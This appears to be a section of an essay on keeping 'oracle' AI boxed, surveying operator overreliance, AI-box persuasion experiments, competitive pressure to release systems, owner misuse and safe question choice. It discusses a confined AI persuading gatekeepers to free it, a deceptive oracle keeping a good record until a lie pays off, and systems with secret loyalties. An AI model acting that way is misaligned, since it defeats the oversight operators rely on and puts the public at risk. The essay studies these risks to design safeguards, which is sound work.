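Human operators can fail by trusting a wrong answer, giving in to persuasion, releasing the AI from containment to gain an advantage, or using a safe system for harmful ends.

### Error and overreliance

People often follow wrong answers even when they could check them. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it about 80 per cent of the time.

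Participants without a chatbot solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71 per cent when its answer was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. Chatbot users were also more confident, by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, although roughly half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. The puzzles were unusually misleading, but a few lines of working would have exposed each wrong answer, and an oracle's operators will often have no such check.

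Operators might expect to learn from experience which systems to trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with students who answered 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then received AI advice on five of them. In an experiment with 420 students, about half discussed the questions with the AI and the rest saw only a one-line hint. The AI was either right about all of the first four questions or wrong about all four. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that students were, on average, 95 per cent sure of.

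| Students who talked to the adviser | Gave up the right answer after four correct answers from the adviser | Gave up the right answer after four wrong answers from the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the truth after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Never learned the truth | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no reliable difference, since the gap between 38 and 48 per cent could easily be due to chance. Feedback taught students to resist a bad adviser, but it also made an adviser with a good record much more persuasive. A deceptive oracle that told the truth until a lie was most useful to it would have a good record, like the adviser that misled 67 per cent of these students.

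The students were also poor at working out why an adviser had been wrong. In an earlier experiment, Jones and colleagues asked them to rate two explanations for a bad adviser's mistakes on a seven-point scale. Honest error scored 5.7 and an instruction to mislead scored 5.9, although the researchers had instructed the adviser to mislead. Operators who similarly fail to distinguish deception from honest error might treat a deceptive system as one that only needs more training.

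Expertise only partly protects operators against wrong suggestions from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers and from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced ones.

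Ordinary practice may be less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessments with the notes of doctors who had not, and detected no difference. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show how they would have responded to a seriously wrong assessment.

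Paying people for correct answers and immediately telling them their results reduces overreliance on AI. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw and Nave tried this with 450 people, and it raised the rate at which they rejected wrong advice from 20 to 42 per cent, so they still accepted most of it. The method also requires someone who knows the right answer, but people consult an oracle mainly about questions that nobody can answer.

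*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, finds that explanations of an AI's recommendations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong ones. It also reports that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to check, which is when their own judgement would be most valuable.

Better displays have had similarly weak results. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI adviser was right 75 per cent of the time. Different interfaces changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they distinguished right advice from wrong. Participants rejected right advice in 20.8 per cent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 per cent, so they were right at most 64 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent if they had always followed the advice.

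Rejecting 20.8 right answers to stop 9.7 wrong ones is still worthwhile if following a wrong answer does more than about 2.1 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Following a wrong route probably doesn't meet that threshold, and following a wrong drug dose may far exceed it. But telling operators to be more sceptical will mostly make them reject more advice, both right and wrong.

Operators can also record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) recommends combining independent human and AI judgements instead of letting people revise theirs after hearing advice. This prevents the AI from influencing the human judgement, but it helps only if people can make an informed judgement themselves. A doctor can do this for a scan, but not for a cancer cure given as a DNA sequence, as in Yudkowsky's example. For such answers, operators have to rely on experiments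 and random audits.

### Persuasion

These errors can all occur even if the system has no aims involving its operators. A boxed system with its own aims might also try to persuade them to release it. Several people told Yudkowsky that no argument could make them open the box, and in 2002 he tested this claim on two of them.

Yudkowsky played the AI in two tests, one in March and one in July. In each, a volunteer played the gatekeeper, who alone could release the AI, and the two talked in a private text chat for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could decide in advance never to release the AI. Yudkowsky would pay $10 if he failed in the first test and $20 if he failed in the second, but both gatekeepers released the AI.

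Yudkowsky then wrote down rules for future tests. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so a trick doesn't count. The person playing the AI may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, and neither player may reveal what they said without the other's consent. He says he followed the restrictions on the AI player in both earlier tests.

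In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he describes three more tests, which he agreed to after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped because he disliked how losing affected him.

The results, which Yudkowsky calls anecdotal, show that a person who feels certain of never opening the box can still be persuaded to open it. They do not show how often gatekeepers would give in. The five gatekeepers were not a random sample, and even if they had been, three releases would be consistent with any underlying rate from about 15 to 95 per cent. Because the conversations are secret, outsiders cannot judge whether the same thing would happen in a laboratory.

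The game also differs from a real case in ways that could make it overstate or understate the risk. A gatekeeper in the game risks only a little money and knows that no dangerous machine exists, whereas a real operator would have far stronger reasons to refuse and could leave the room. But the AI player was only human and had a single evening. Other people have since played the game with mixed results. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reports winning once on each side, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is by a gatekeeper who gave in. Players choose whether to publish, so such reports can't reliably show how often the AI player wins.

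Controlled trials provide much better evidence about weaker kinds of influence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations in total. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still shifted opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After 43 of the debaters had practised against the AI that beat them, its lead was still 4.1 points.

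In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to a children's charity. Compared with people who had discussed something unrelated, those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more on average, and those who had talked to an AI system gave about 21 pence more.

These results don't show that an AI system could persuade a trained operator to break a rule, since most participants had little at stake and no instructions to resist. The average shift that the AI systems produced also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, though this would help little if an operator had already released a system from containment. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with whether participants thought their partner had made things up.

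An AI system may influence its operators even when nobody has told it to persuade them. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had 616 people talk aloud with an AI system about feminism. Some heard it argue for one side or the other, and others spoke to a version with no instructions to take a position. That version also shifted opinions, in favour of feminism. An instruction to stay neutral is therefore weak evidence that an oracle's answers won't influence its readers' opinions.

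Short answers seem to make an AI less persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages about as short and slow as the debaters' own, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. In Jones and colleagues' experiment with 420 students, 42 per cent of those who discussed the last question gave up their right answer, compared with 17 per cent of those who saw only the hint. Both results favour low-bandwidth oracles. But an AI that is only as persuasive as an expert human is still a risk, since Yudkowsky won three AI-box games without superhuman ability. Short answers also leave out explanations that operators may need.

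Training can also make people harder to persuade. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who played the part of a language model going through its training had 42 per cent lower odds of being persuaded by an AI system afterwards. That would reduce an even chance of being persuaded to about 37 per cent. This is useful for ordinary consumers, but operators who face repeated attempts would need much more protection.

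A more promising remedy is to stop relying on one person. *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread on a games forum, includes a comparison with prisons. Many prisoners presumably argue for their release, but very few get out that way, because a prison has rules, checks on decisions and penalties for disloyal guards. Suppose a box opens only if five people all agree, and each has a 60 per cent chance of giving in. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five agree is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. If any argument that convinces one of them convinces them all, the chance is still 60 per cent. Yudkowsky suggested tests with a committee of gatekeepers, but did not have time to run them himself.

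Containing an AI differs from guarding prisoners, who are no cleverer than their guards and whom the guards intend to keep locked up. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* treats persuasion as the escape route that remains once the physical box is good enough, but still recommends the box because it closes the others.

### Competition and deliberate release

An institution that resists every argument from the machine may still open the box for its own reasons. Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) discusses several. A company might want the profits from an unrestricted system or fear a rival that has one. Other owners might have criminal aims, think confinement is morally wrong, or be too confident that the system is safe. A desperate owner, such as a firm close to bankruptcy, might take the risk because it has little left to lose.

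Sotala calls such scenarios disjunctive because any one of them is enough. Suppose each project with a dangerous system has a 5 per cent chance of releasing it in any year. A single project would have a 23 per cent chance of releasing its system within five years. With ten independent projects, the chance of at least one release is 40 per cent in the first year and 92 per cent within five years. Perfect containment at nine of the ten would only bring the five-year figure back to 23 per cent.

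Opening the box can also be rational for each owner even when it leaves all of them worse off. Suppose two companies each earn £10 billion a year while both keep their systems boxed. If only one opens its box, it earns £15 billion and the other earns £4 billion. If both open, each earns £7 billion. Each company earns more by opening, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. They also pass most of the risk on to people who own no part of either company. Gwern's argument that agents will outcompete tools gives one reason to expect payoffs like these.

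An owner can also lose control of an oracle that remains confined. Sotala describes a confined system that effectively makes the decisions because people lack the time or confidence to question its advice. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* adds that an oracle could become so important to the economy that nobody would dare to switch it off. For example, a government that had used an oracle to manage its electricity supply for ten years might no longer employ anyone who could do it without one. It could keep a trained human team, but it would have to pay for work that the oracle did better, and would be tempted to stop after a few years without problems.

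Sotala complained that the best-known papers on containment, including those by Chalmers, by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, and by Babcock and colleagues, discussed only whether containment was feasible, and so gave the impression that a working box would be enough. The complaint is slightly too broad, because Babcock and colleagues did warn that competitive developers would reject heavy containment. But the main point is right, since none of the theorems about containment deals with an owner who wants to let the AI out.

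Another researcher replied to Sotala that everyone who had done useful work on oracles already took this for granted. In this view, leaving oracles with several organisations for a long time would be a disaster, and the real question was whether a project with the only oracle for six months could use it to make the world safe. The researcher thought people seldom said so publicly because it would sound like asking to run the universe.

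The plan is coherent, but it requires a project to have such a lead, know that it has one and keep rivals from stealing the system. The project must also find something it can do in six months that removes the danger posed by all later projects.

Governments could instead change the payoffs. Aguirre's proposals might do this through fines or liability. If opening a box cost a company £6 billion in such penalties, then in the example above it would earn £9 billion by opening alone and £10 billion by staying closed. In the other case, it would earn £1 billion by opening and £4 billion by staying closed. The law would have to bind every competitor, and it would need inspectors who could tell a boxed system from an unboxed one, even though both may run the same software on the same kind of machine. Light containment would also reduce the gain from opening a box, but it may be too weak for the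 most capable systems.

### Misuse by the owners

A project that used its lead to stop all its rivals would need enormous power, and would decide for itself how to use that power. An oracle that works perfectly makes this problem worse, because every safeguard against manipulation makes its answers more reliable for everyone, including people with bad intentions.

Even a modest oracle could give its owners a great deal of power. Suppose a low-bandwidth oracle picks from a list of companies the one whose shares will do best next week, and its owners earn an extra 1 per cent a week by following it. In ten years, £10 million would become about £1.8 billion, if their own trades did not move prices too much. Nothing has gone wrong technically, because the oracle has stayed in its box and output only company names, but its owners can now buy newspapers, fund campaigns and hire the best people in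 any field.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways highly persuasive AI could concentrate influence. The best systems might go mainly to those with the most resources, such as large companies, political campaigns and states. Or everyone might have equal access, in which case power would go to the companies that build the systems, which could decide which positions their models argue for. An oracle's owner could gain influence in a similar way by deciding which questions it answers. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that cheap persuasion might help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals, so the outcome depends on who gets access and on what terms.

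*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers a more extreme case, in which a small group uses AI to seize a state. In the past, people who seized power needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse, but AI systems doing the same work might not refuse. An oracle cannot replace soldiers, but it could replace the analysts and strategists who might object to a plan or tell a journalist about it. Davidson and colleagues also warn of AI systems with secret loyalties. An oracle with a secret loyalty might answer every question accurately except the few that affected its patron.

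One recommendation is to give several independent groups access to the most capable systems, so that no single group has an overwhelming advantage. This conflicts with the advice about competition, because each additional group might release its system from confinement. Instead, several groups could share one confined machine that none of them could use without the others.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that operators publish their questions in advance and ask only those that at least 90% of voters approve. An owner who wanted to ask how to ruin a competitor or win an election would have to publish that question, and three out of 20 voters could block it.

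How well the nine-tenths rule works depends on who votes. A company's directors might approve a question that would ruin its customers, and the world's governments might never reach nine-tenths agreement on anything important. A high threshold also blocks good questions. If three of the 20 voters represented countries that profited from a disease, they could prevent anyone from asking for a cure. Voters also need to recognise a harmful question, which is hard when it concerns a technical detail whose uses only a few specialists understand. Finally, the owner must be unable to put an unpublished question to the machine or to a copy of it.

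### Choosing questions

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also advise operators to ask for predictions before plans, and to prefer questions whose answers are narrow, easy to check and easy to reverse. These rules don't require anyone to know the system's goals, and they limit the damage from both accidental and deliberate errors.

Predictions are a good place to start because operators can check them against what happens. An operator who asks for a forecast of next year's wheat harvest can compare it with the actual harvest, and learn something about the oracle without changing how anyone farms. A plan is harder to judge because people who follow it never see what would have happened otherwise. The best early questions are about outcomes that the forecast itself won't affect.

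Suppose the operators ask for a better bulldozer. They can specify its weight, price, fuel consumption and pushing force. Engineers can study the drawings, build one machine and drive it around a fenced field for a month. If it breaks down, the manufacturer loses the cost of the prototype and keeps selling the old model.

If the operators ask an oracle to design a new world economy, they first have to say what would make it better, which means deciding how much growth to give up for equality, or how much income for leisure. People have disagreed about this for centuries, and if the operators left these choices open, the oracle would be choosing values for everyone. A trial in one town would be poor evidence, since the town would still trade with the old economy. The full results might take 30 years to appear. By then firms would have closed, people would have trained for different jobs, and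 the groups that had gained from the change would resist any attempt to undo it.

| | Better bulldozer | New world economy |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as better | A few measurements | Disputed values |
| Test before use | One prototype in a field | None on a realistic scale |
| Time until mistakes appear | Weeks or months | Decades |
| Cost of going back | One machine | Possibly impossible |
| People who must live with the answer | Mainly buyers, drivers and those nearby | Everyone |

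Operators who want help with the economy can break the request into smaller questions. They might ask what would happen to rents in one city if the city changed a tax, compare the answer with economists' forecasts, and try the change for two years. This is slow, and a series of individually sensible answers could still lead to an outcome nobody would have chosen, so someone has to review from time to time where the whole series is leading.

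Operators also have to follow all the rules at once. A recipe for a new pathogen would be a narrow answer that a laboratory could check, but nobody could recall the pathogen after its release. A request for a vaccine against it might be just as narrow and could save many lives, yet the answer might reveal how the pathogen works. Operators would have to decide whether to ask before they could see the answer.
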